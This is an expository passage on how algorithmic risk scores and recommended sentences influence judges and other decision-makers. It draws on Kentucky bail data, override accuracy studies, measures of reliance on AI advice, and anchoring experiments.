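To separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score shown beside it, researchers need the recommendation to change while the score stays the same. This can happen when a legislature adopts new recommendations or an agency reprograms its software. For example, a defendant with 10 points on Kentucky's checklist had the same predicted risk in May 2011 as in July 2011, but state law recommended releasing him without money bail in July and not in May.

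A rise in releases between May and July could have other causes, such as a crowded jail or a new chief judge. To account for these, researchers can use a comparison group whose recommendation did not change. Suppose releases rise by 15 percentage points among people with the new recommendation and by 3 points in the comparison group. The estimated effect of the recommendation is then 12 points, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if, for example, a crowded jail leads judges to release more moderate-risk defendants but not more high-risk ones. Albright uses Kentucky's law to study recommendations in this way, and a 2017 change to the detention tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) allows a similar comparison.

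### Judges who override well and judges who override badly

Angelova and colleagues also asked whether overrides made release decisions more accurate. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she is good at assessing risk. So they compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who disagrees with the tool only about where to put the cut-off would match it on this test, but one who picks the wrong people to release would do worse.

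The tool would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Defendants reached judges more or less at random, depending on the shift, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the cases of judges who released almost everyone.

About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' choices led to misconduct by an extra 2.4 per cent of the people released. The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The overall misconduct rates are consistent with this estimate. Of the people judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone.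 On those figures, the people in jail posed less risk, on average, than the people judges released.

The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an adherence rate would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of facts that the tool lacked. They were also less swayed by unrelated events. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges released fewer of the other defendants who came before them, while the more accurate judges barely changed. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, describes a survey in which the more accurate judges said they gave weight to drug problems and the ability to pay bail. The less accurate judges put more weight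 on demographic factors, including race.

The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent missed hearings and new arrests. Local law gives them no other aim, but a judge who jailed low-risk people because their charges were shocking would appear bad at predicting risk when she was pursuing a different goal. The researchers found similar results with other definitions of misconduct. The less accurate judges also did worse on racial fairness, so concern for fairness doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

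In this city the tool did better than most judges, whereas in Dane County judges did better than the PSA. The studies involved different tools and courts, but they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues used the tool to choose whom to release while keeping each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. Some of the PSA's errors may therefore have come from a cut-off that was too strict, and it might have done better if it had released as many people as the judges did.

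### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Court records don't show what a judge thought before she read the tool's report. In an experiment, researchers can ask people for their own answer first, then show them the tool's answer and let them choose between the two. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses such experiments to separate the mistake of following the tool too often or too rarely from the mistake of following it in the wrong cases.

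They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of cases in which she follows the tool, out of those where it disagrees with her own answer. If everyone in our two offices who already agreed with the tool kept their answer, office A followed it in 5 of 15 disagreements and office B in 30 of 60. A's reliance level is therefore 33 per cent and B's is 50 per cent, although A has the higher adherence rate.

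Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about whether each of 100 defendants will miss court, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 cases the defendant has a long record, and the tool is right in 40. In the other 50 he has a short record, and the tool is right in 15. Always following the tool gives 55 correct answers, and always following the judge gives 45. The better of these scores, 55, is the *rational baseline*. Somebody who knew these success rates would follow the tool for long records and the judge for short ones, and would get 40 + 35 = 75 right. This score is the *rational benchmark*. Reaching it means following the tool in half of the cases, which is a reliance level of 50 per cent.

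Now suppose the judge follows the tool in 70 of the 100 cases. The best she could do at that level is to follow it for all 50 long records and 20 of the short ones, which gives an average of 40 + 6 + 21 = 67 correct answers. Relying on the tool too much has cost her 75 − 67 = 8 answers, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. But suppose she actually follows it for 40 long records and 30 short ones. She then gets 57 right on average, and the further 10 wrong answers are *discrimination loss*, the cost of failing to tell good advice from bad. (They divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 20 here, so the losses are 0.4 and 0.5.)

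Many researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that standard, even the ideal decision-maker in this example makes mistakes, because she accepts wrong advice about 10 people with long records and has no way of knowing which 10. Guo and colleagues measure how much worse decisions become when people rely too much on advice, as well as the amount of excess reliance. If the judge and the tool were equally accurate and nothing in the file showed which was right, she could follow the tool in any share of cases without making worse decisions on average.

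Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed the over-reliance but found that it reduced accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from people misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answers on, so telling them to trust it less would have helped little. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

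The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. If every hotel review is unique, a computer can look up the right answer for each one, so the ideal decision-maker appears to know more than anyone could. Guo and colleagues used this higher benchmark for their main results. They also tried a lower one, made by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

A designer can also reduce discrimination loss by changing the recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 people play an online hiring game in which participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Participants also knew that all the engineering applicants were good hires. One algorithm gave the best recommendation for each personality type across all applicants. Another gave the best recommendation for each type among only the sales and communications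 applicants, where participants needed help. Participants with the second algorithm went against its recommendations more often, in 26 per cent of decisions compared with 20 per cent, but they also made the right choice more often, in 82 per cent of decisions compared with 76 per cent.

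## What a recommendation adds when the prediction stays the same

On 8 June 2011, Kentucky began to advise judges against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Court staff calculated risk the same way as before, and judges could already ask for the risk level. Albright found that the advice still made a considerable difference, which suggests that judges did not use it only to learn how risky a defendant was.

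### Two comparisons

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and the end of June 2013, a period in which the checklist did not change. The court's files contain risk levels but not points, so she rebuilt each defendant's score from the checklist answers. The law that introduced the recommendation also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed the mix of people coming before judges, so she left out the types of case that were supposed to end in a citation under the law.

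In a broader analysis, Albright compares defendants with low or moderate scores, who gained a recommendation in June, with high-risk defendants, who had none in either period. Before June, judges gave the low-risk and moderate-risk group bail without money, which she calls *lenient bail*, in 31 per cent of cases. Afterwards the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the law, but Albright has less than three months of earlier data to check this.

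The rise in lenient bail appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Among defendants with a score of 0, the rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60 per cent. Among those with a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18 per cent, an increase of more than half.

The narrower comparison covers only cases near the cut-off of 14. After June, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap. Defendants above the cut-off were also labelled "high" instead of "moderate", and about 60 per cent of them had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 40 per cent of those below.

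Both of those differences also existed before June, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called *difference in discontinuities*, leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16 per cent of defendants who scored exactly 14, so this is a relative increase of about 40 per cent.

### Judges who had not been hearing the risk level

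Staff could leave the risk level out of the phone call until the June law required them to include it. A judge who had never heard it would then have received a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, so the 6.2 points would include the effect of both. Court records don't show what staff and judges discussed on the phone.

Albright uses the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, to estimate how often judges had been using the level before June. The label changes there from "low" to "moderate", but the recommendation doesn't change. Before June, defendants on both sides of the cut-off had no recommendation, and afterwards they had the same one. A jump in lenient bail at this cut-off should therefore come from the label. The jump was 7.9 percentage points before June and 9.9 after. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally strongly in both periods, judges had been using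 the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9/9.9) before June.

In the other 20 per cent, the label was new. The correction is therefore

*effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high".*

Before June, the old gap of 6.5 points consisted of 80 per cent of the label's effect plus any effect of the felony convictions, so the label's full effect was at most 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise in lenient bail of 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases. McKay's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and earlier drafts of Albright's paper give 50 per cent. The April 2025 version of Albright's paper treats the uncorrected estimates as upper bounds.

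The range of 30 to 40 per cent looks more precise than it is. It reflects uncertainty about the size of the label's effect but treats the estimated jumps as exact, even though chance could easily produce the difference between 7.9 and 9.9. It also assumes that judges who hadn't been hearing the level would have reacted to it like those who had.

Another check avoids these assumptions. About 7 per cent of the cases involved a misdemeanour and a score of zero, which means no missed hearings, no pending case and no convictions. A judge could easily see that such a defendant was low-risk, so she would have learned almost nothing from the label "low". Yet the share of this group given lenient bail, which requires no money, rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66 per cent.

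The recommendation influenced judges in a way the prediction didn't, but it was far from working as a rule. Even after the rise in lenient bail, judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the state had advised against it. Releases changed less than bail did. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation. Some defendants who got lenient bail would have paid money bail and gone home anyway, and the law's effect also faded with time. Albright measured what judges decided, not what defendants did next, so her results don't show whether the decisions got better.

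### Blame as a cost

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, but nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail would have behaved. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. Albright cites reports that New York judges, after the state changed its bail laws, said in court that they were releasing people only "because the law forced them to".

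A simplified version of the argument needs only a few symbols. Suppose the judge either releases or detains. Let *p* be her estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested, *d* the cost to her of detaining him, and *m* the cost to her of a release that goes wrong. Releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, so she releases him when

*p < d/m.*

If a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a failed release by *k*, she releases him when *p < d/(m − k)*. If a recommendation to detain increases that blame by *k*, she releases him only when *p < d/(m + k)*. With *d* = 1 and *m* = 4, the thresholds are as follows.

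| Output | Cost of a failed release | Judge releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 4 | 25% |
| Release recommended (*k* = 2) | 2 | 50% |
| Detention recommended (*k* = 4) | 8 | 12.5% |

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's beliefs about the defendant. With no recommendation, the judge detains a defendant with a 30 per cent risk and releases one with a 20 per cent risk. The judge releases the first if the recommendation is to release him, and detains the second if the recommendation is to detain him.

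If the recommendation to release removed 3 units of blame instead of 2, the threshold would reach 100 per cent. The judge would then release everyone the tool recommended releasing, whatever she thought of the risk, and the output would work as a rule. A recommendation to detain can't quite work as a rule in the model, because a judge who is certain enough that the defendant will behave always releases him. But with enough blame she would have to be very certain. If *k* were 36, she would release only people whose risk was below 2.5 per cent.

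*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a closely related model. A person chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant or ordering a medical test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. Either kind of mistake brings a loss, and the loss is larger if the person went against the recommendation. A recommendation to release therefore makes a needless detention worse for the person deciding, whereas in Albright's account it makes a failed release more forgivable.

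McLaughlin and Spiess's model and Albright's can give the same numbers. If a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a failed release as a loss of 3, the threshold in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Adding 2 to the loss from a needless detention raises it to 3/(3 + 3), or 50 per cent, and adding 4 to the loss from a failed release lowers it to 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5 per cent. The two models match on detention recommendations. On release recommendations, Albright's account is more believable for bail, because nobody can prove that a detention was needless, so a judge can rarely get into trouble for one.

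In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a mistake can be worse for people who went against a recommendation, even if nobody blames them. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits and public backlash as possible reasons, but also *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People may see a result as a loss if they compare it with what would have happened had they taken the advice. A doctor whose decisions nobody reviews might still feel worse about missing a disease if the software had recommended a test.

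Whatever its source, the extra penalty can keep a person from acting on what she knows. Suppose the tool recommends detention for a group of defendants with a 40 per cent risk, and the judge learns that one of them was in hospital on the day he missed his hearing. She lowers her estimate for him to 20 per cent. Without the recommendation she would release him, but the recommendation lowers her threshold for detention to 12.5 per cent, so she keeps him in jail. The main argument for having a judge is that she may know facts the algorithm lacks, but here such a fact does not change her decision.

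McLaughlin and Spiess count this as an inefficiency, but their main model assumes that the judge and the designer agree about the ordinary costs. Kentucky's legislators disagreed with their judges about these costs. Suppose that a failed release does 2 units of harm to the public, but a judge treats it as 4 because she also fears for her reputation. A recommendation that removes 2 units of blame then moves her to the threshold that is best for the public. Albright similarly argues that recommendations can bring officials' incentives closer to a policymaker's aims. Whether the extra adherence in Kentucky was a distortion or a correction therefore depends on whether judges had been too cautious before.

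### Other explanations for the rise

Bail records show what judges did but not what they were afraid of, and several other explanations would produce the same numbers.

Judges may simply have deferred to the legislature. The recommendation came in a statute, which a judge can obey without thinking about her reputation. The New York judges' remark fits this explanation about as well as it fits an explanation based on blame. In Dane County, where the recommendation came from a county's risk tool rather than from state legislators, the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. This is only weak evidence that the statute mattered, because Dane County's judges already ordered signature bonds in three-quarters of cases and had less room to become more lenient.

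The recommendation may also have worked as a default. A judge who wanted money bail now had to give a reason. This took only a few words on the phone, but people often stay with a default to avoid even very little effort. If going against the recommendation places a burden of *e* on the judge, whatever the defendant does later, she releases him when *p < (d + e)/m*. With *e* = 1, the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent, just as it did when the recommendation removed 2 units of blame.

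Judges may instead have learned something about norms. A judge who hears that the state wants moderate-risk people released may conclude that detaining them is worse than she had thought. Her *d* then rises from 1 to 2, which again puts the threshold at 50 per cent.

A more serious objection to Albright's argument is that the recommendation may have changed judges' predictions. Her test assumes that a judge who already knows the risk level learns nothing more about risk from the recommendation. But "moderate" doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so advice to release moderate-risk defendants might have led judges to think such people were safer than the word had suggested. This is unlikely to fully explain the results, because there was also a rise among defendants with no record and a minor charge, and judges hardly needed advice to see that these people were safe.

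That group is also hard to explain by fear of blame. Suppose such a defendant has a 5 per cent chance of missing court or being arrested. In the simplified model, a judge who jails him must consider a failed release more than 20 times as bad as a detention. If she thinks half of such defendants could pay the bail and go home, the ratio is still more than 10. Some judges may fear bad publicity that much, but it is at least as plausible that judges required money bail out of habit, and that having to give a reason interrupted the habit.

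### Judges before an election

Blame matters more to a judge who is about to face the voters, but a default takes no more effort to override in an election year than in any other. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies judges who have to win competitive partisan elections. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the judges were up for re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20 per cent of cases, but judges released about two-thirds of those defendants.

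Angelova and colleagues compared the two groups of judges quarter by quarter. Just before the election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their adherence returned to its usual level soon afterwards. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests changed little, so the extra adherence did not noticeably improve outcomes. Angelova and colleagues also report the risk scores, felony charges and number of charges in each quarter, to check whether the judges facing re-election were simply getting different cases.

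The timing favours blame over the other explanations, since nobody rewrote the law or redesigned the tool for the campaign. But it doesn't show that the recommendation made judges fear blame. An election makes any failed release worse for a judge, so judges might have jailed more high-risk defendants even if the tool had recommended nothing. In the model, doubling *m* from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold to 12.5 per cent, and so does leaving *m* at 4 and adding 4 units of blame for ignoring the recommendation. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need data on similar defendants with the same score but no recommendation, before the same election. The study also concerns recommendations to detain, while Kentucky's were to release.

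Judges can also cite an output to protect themselves without being influenced by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges invoked risk scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Among other pressures, they had to follow the law under public scrutiny. A judge who has already decided to jail someone can cite a high score afterwards, and in the court's records this looks the same as following the score.

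It is doubtful that the public assigns blame in this way. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two pre-registered survey experiments about judges who use algorithms, with three representative American samples. They tested the worry that officials would rely too much on an algorithm because they feared punishment for departing from its advice, and the results did not support it. This weakens the blame explanation but does not refute it, because the model assumes only that judges expect to be blamed. Judges may be wrong about the average voter, or may be thinking of a newspaper or an opponent's campaign advertisement.

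The evidence that Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why it did. Blame probably contributed, but a mixture of blame, habit and deference to the statute would fit the bail data as well as blame alone.

### Recommending only in some cases

If people are reluctant to override a recommendation, a designer can make the tool give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that when judges fear the consequences of releasing someone against advice, the tool should recommend detention only above a higher risk threshold than the designer would otherwise choose. The tool can also have a third output, "don't know", for the cases where it is least certain.

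Suppose the tool identifies 100 defendants with an average risk of 30 per cent, and the judge can tell from the hearing which 50 have a risk of 15 per cent and which 50 have a risk of 45 per cent. As before, a detention counts as a loss of 1 and a failed release as a loss of 4. If the tool recommends detention and this lowers the judge's threshold to 12.5 per cent, she detains all 100, for a loss of 100. If the tool makes no recommendation, her threshold is 25 per cent. She detains the riskier 50, for a loss of 50, and releases the others, of whom 7.5 are expected to fail, for an expected loss of 30 and a total of 80. Making no recommendation is better here because the judge has useful information of her own and is free to act on it. The lack of a recommendation can also inform a judge who knows how the tool works, since she can infer that the risk is neither very low nor very high.

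McLaughlin and Spiess apply the same reasoning to outputs that contain only a prediction. A doctor may treat a high score as an instruction to order a test, even if the software recommends nothing. Withholding the score in borderline cases gives the doctor less information but may still improve decisions.

Kentucky's law also made recommendations selectively, with none for high-risk defendants. The rate of lenient bail above the cut-off barely changed, even though judges could have taken the lack of a recommendation as a hint to ask those defendants for money.

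McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea directly in an online hiring game. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithms used only the applicant's personality type (A to E). Two of the algorithms made no recommendation for some applicants. Each participant judged 25 imaginary applicants and earned $2.04, plus a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. All of the engineers were good hires, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. A participant who made the best possible use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76 per cent of the time.

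The researchers assigned about 240 people to each of four algorithms and about 120 to a control group with no recommendations. The table lists each algorithm's advice for the five types, how often participants made the right decision, and how often they went against the advice.

| Algorithm | A | B and C | D | E | Right decisions | Against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | – |
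| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The predictive algorithm gives the advice that works best for each type across all applicants, while the complementary algorithm considers only sales and communications applicants. The two triage algorithms give advice for a type only if following it would do at least as well, on average, as the choices of a sensible participant who knows the job. Complementary triage excludes engineering applicants from this comparison. Neither triage algorithm makes a recommendation for types B and C, because participants would do better on average by relying on the job.

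Withholding some advice raised the share of right decisions by 2.6 percentage points compared with the predictive algorithm, and aiming the advice at the applicants whom participants found difficult raised it by 5.4. Doing both was no better than aiming the advice alone, since the difference between 80.1% and 81.6% is small enough to be chance. In theory, doing both should have been clearly best, because a perfectly rational participant with that algorithm would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions.

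When real participants had to decide alone, they were erratic and hired applicants roughly in proportion to the odds. If 60 per cent of a group were good, they tended to hire about 60 per cent, although hiring everyone would have given more right answers. Leaving a decision to a person helps only if the person makes good use of what she knows. Many participants also misunderstood the advice. Of the 961 who had an algorithm, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked. The differences between algorithms were larger among people who had answered every question correctly, and mostly not significant among the rest.

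The experiment did not test the blame explanation. Participants lost the same bonus for a wrong decision whether they had followed the algorithm or gone against it, and their mistakes would not be reported in the press. They readily overrode bad advice about engineers, which judges facing re-election might not do. The results are good evidence that it matters which cases get a recommendation, but they don't show whether a "don't know" from the algorithm reduces anyone's fear of blame.

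Anyone designing such a tool for a real organisation has to work out where people need help. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method they call *learning from mistakes*, in which the designer looks at decisions people made without a tool and recommends an action only where reversing those decisions would have improved outcomes on average.

In the control group, 43 per cent of the type A applicants whom participants hired were bad. If participants had followed advice against hiring type A indiscriminately, it would have reversed more good decisions than bad ones, so the rule makes no recommendation for type A. Of the type E applicants whom participants rejected, 53 per cent were good, so the rule recommends hiring type E. If participants were at least twice as likely to accept advice when it corrected a mistake as when it reversed a good decision, the share of mistakes needed to justify advice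 would fall from one half to one third or less, and the rule would advise against hiring type A.

A bail court would find this difficult, because it can't observe which of its detentions were mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess propose instead trying several sets of recommendations on randomly chosen cases, then using whichever set had the best results for each type of defendant. This works only if judges respond to a given recommendation the same way whichever set it belongs to, and they may not.

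## How recommended amounts pull decisions towards them

A judge can only accept or reject a recommendation to release a defendant without money bail, but she can move part of the way towards a recommended prison sentence. If she is inclined to give 24 months and a sentencing tool recommends 36, she may settle on 30. A court that counts only exact matches as adherence would record this as an override, even though the recommendation raised the sentence by six months.

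### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure this kind of partial following with the *weight of advice*:

*weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer).*

A judge who moves from a sentence of 24 months to 30 after seeing a recommendation of 36 gives the advice a weight of (30 − 24)/(36 − 24), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored it, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it.

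Moving halfway towards a tool's recommendation can be sensible. If the person's estimate and the tool's are equally accurate, neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are unrelated, the best guess is the midpoint. If the tool is more accurate, the person should move further. The best weight on the tool's estimate is the variance of her own errors (their average square) divided by the sum of her variance and the tool's. If her errors are typically twice as large as the tool's, her variance is four times as large, so the best weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. This reasoning suits quantities that can be checked later, such as the number of days of nursing a patient needs. Nobody can check a criminal sentence this way, though a judge may still treat a guideline as evidence of what other people consider fair.

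Pressure to follow the recommendation can produce the same weight. Suppose the judge's discomfort with a sentence grows with the square of its distance from her own 24 months, and the blame she expects grows with the square of its distance from the recommended 36. If she cares equally about both, their total is smallest at 30 months. A weight of 0.5 could therefore come from a judge who trusts the tool as much as herself, or from one who thinks it worthless and wants to avoid blame. If she cared only a quarter as much about the blame as about the discomfort, she would still move to 26.4 months. Such a mild penalty would change a yes-or-no decision only if the case was close.

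The measure also fails in some common situations. If the judge's first answer is already 36 months, the formula divides by zero, even though the agreement may have made her more confident. If her first answer is 35 and she ends at 38, her weight is 3, which is a poor measure of how much she valued the advice. If five judges adopt the recommendation and five ignore it, their average weight is 0.5, although none of them compromised. The formula also requires a first answer, which courts don't record. Experimenters can ask for one, but people may be more reluctant to change a number once they have committed to it.

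### Numbers that carry no information

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a number to pull a person's estimate towards it, even when the number has nothing to do with the question. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw the larger number gave larger estimates.

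The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether this also happens to lawyers. According to the teaching site InThinking, the participants in one early experiment on prosecutors' demands were 19 young trial judges. In another experiment, a computer science student played the prosecutor. In *Anchoring effect*, the psychologists report that judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12. Dividing the 8 months by the 22-month difference between the demands gives about 0.36. This ratio is a rough group equivalent of the weight of advice, and calculating it doesn't require anyone's first answer.

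A judge might still think that a student had read the file and had a point. The later experiments, published in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), removed that possibility. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes how practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences, about 6 months compared with 4, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*

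In another version, participants produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a total of three or nine. Although 79 per cent of the participants said the number was not relevant to their decision, it affected their sentences. Kahneman gives the average sentences as 8 months after a nine and 5 months after a three, so the sentences differed by half as much as the dice totals. He describes the participants as experienced judges, but according to Englich's own account they were junior lawyers with some practice in criminal courts.

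In these studies, recommended amounts influenced experienced judges as much as junior lawyers, but the judges felt more certain of their answers. Defence lawyers also moved their proposals towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. If a court hopes the defence will correct an excessive recommended amount, that amount may therefore have already raised the defence's proposal.

One explanation, called *selective accessibility*, is that people test an anchor by looking for reasons it could be right. A judge who considers whether nine months is too long may think of the woman's eleven earlier thefts, which then weigh more heavily in the sentence. Another explanation is that people assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning a number. That assumption is reasonable for a prosecutor's demand, but it can't explain the effect of a dice roll.

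These experiments are weaker evidence about real courts than the dice story suggests. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that Englich and her colleagues usually asked participants first whether the demand was too high or too low. Judges don't have to answer that question in court, and in one of Englich's own studies the effect could disappear without it. The number's relevance may also matter. Gloeckner and Englich (2015), in *When Relevance Matters*, compared anchors that carried some information with anchors that clearly carried none, and Imhoff and Nickolaus report that the uninformative anchors had no effect in that study.

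Anchoring in general has replicated much better. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a large replication project in which the effects were two to three times as large as in the original studies. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three well-known experiments with 657 people and again found strong anchoring. They found no evidence that the effect depended on whether people enjoyed thinking hard, were distracted, or had received a warning. Warning judges about anchoring in training may therefore do little to stop it.

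### Two demands in the same case

Judges usually hear more than one recommended sentence, and the recommendations aren't random numbers. Imhoff and Nickolaus designed a more realistic experiment and registered their predictions before running it. They gave 475 German law students a file about a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle. The file contained police, medical and witness reports, the relevant law, and closing speeches from both sides. They varied the sentence each side demanded and the order of the speeches, and did not ask the students to comment on either number. All figures in the table are in months.

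| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. The order of the demands made no detectable difference, which contradicts an earlier worry that prosecutors in Germany gain an unfair advantage by speaking first. However, a summary of legal anchoring research from Palo Alto University suggests that a counter-demand can't do much to reduce the pull of the first one. The summary covers both civil and criminal cases, and the effects were somewhat weaker in criminal cases.

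The students agreed with one another less when the demands were further apart, which the averages do not show. The first and third rows have the same midpoint, 90 months, and similar average sentences. But when the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 or 21 months, depending on the order. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 or 28. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that most students did not compromise between the two demands. Some moved towards the prosecution and others towards the defence, so a defendant's sentence depended more on who was judging him.

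The students may have had good reason to follow the demands. Both came from legal professionals who knew the case, so the numbers could be evidence of a reasonable sentence. The experiment shows that the demands influenced the students, but not that they made anybody's judgement worse. It also involved students and an imaginary defendant, and people may think less carefully when nobody will go to prison.

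### When the worksheet is wrong

Errors in calculating recommended sentences allow a similar test in real courts. In Maryland, court professionals complete a worksheet that converts the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, which judges don't have to follow. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, looked for cases in the state's circuit courts where the recommendation did not match the recorded facts.

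Suppose the correct recommendation for a robbery is 5 to 10 years, but an arithmetic mistake changes it to 3 to 8. A judge who decides from the facts alone should give the same sentence as she would with a correct worksheet. If defendants with such mistakes receive shorter sentences than similar defendants without them, the recommended number has influenced the judge. This comparison works only if the mistakes are accidental. It would fail if, for example, staff deliberately entered fewer points for defendants who seemed likely to get a lenient sentence anyway. Bushway and colleagues considered the errors unrelated to what judges wanted.

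Researchers found that sentencing recommendations influenced judges' sentences for drug and violent crimes, even though the guidelines were only advisory. When a recommendation for a violent crime was mistaken, judges tended to follow it if it was too low but discount it if it was too high. They did not show this asymmetry for drug and property crimes, which are simpler and more common.

Anchoring alone would pull sentences both up and down, so it probably doesn't fully explain the violent cases. Judges may have thought the correct recommendations too severe and welcomed a lower number, which also helped them justify a lenient sentence. A surprisingly high number may have prompted them to check the worksheet. An average weight of advice would have hidden this difference between how judges responded to low and high numbers.

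A miscalculated recommendation comes close to a test of whether an output works as a rule, because the output differs from the amount the facts support. But a judge who misses the mistake doesn't believe the number is wrong, and may simply trust the arithmetic. Bushway and colleagues also found that staff who completed more worksheets made fewer errors, so practice made miscalculated recommendations less common.

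The guidelines influenced sentences, but their net effect on time served appears to have been small. Parole boards, which decide when many prisoners are released, offset much of what remained of the guidelines' effect.

### The federal guidelines after *Booker*

The largest American system of recommended amounts began with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which Congress passed because it believed similar offenders were getting very different sentences. The Act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which published its first guidelines in 1987. Many judges resented the loss of discretion, and *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines* reports that more than a hundred district courts struck the Act down. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1989.

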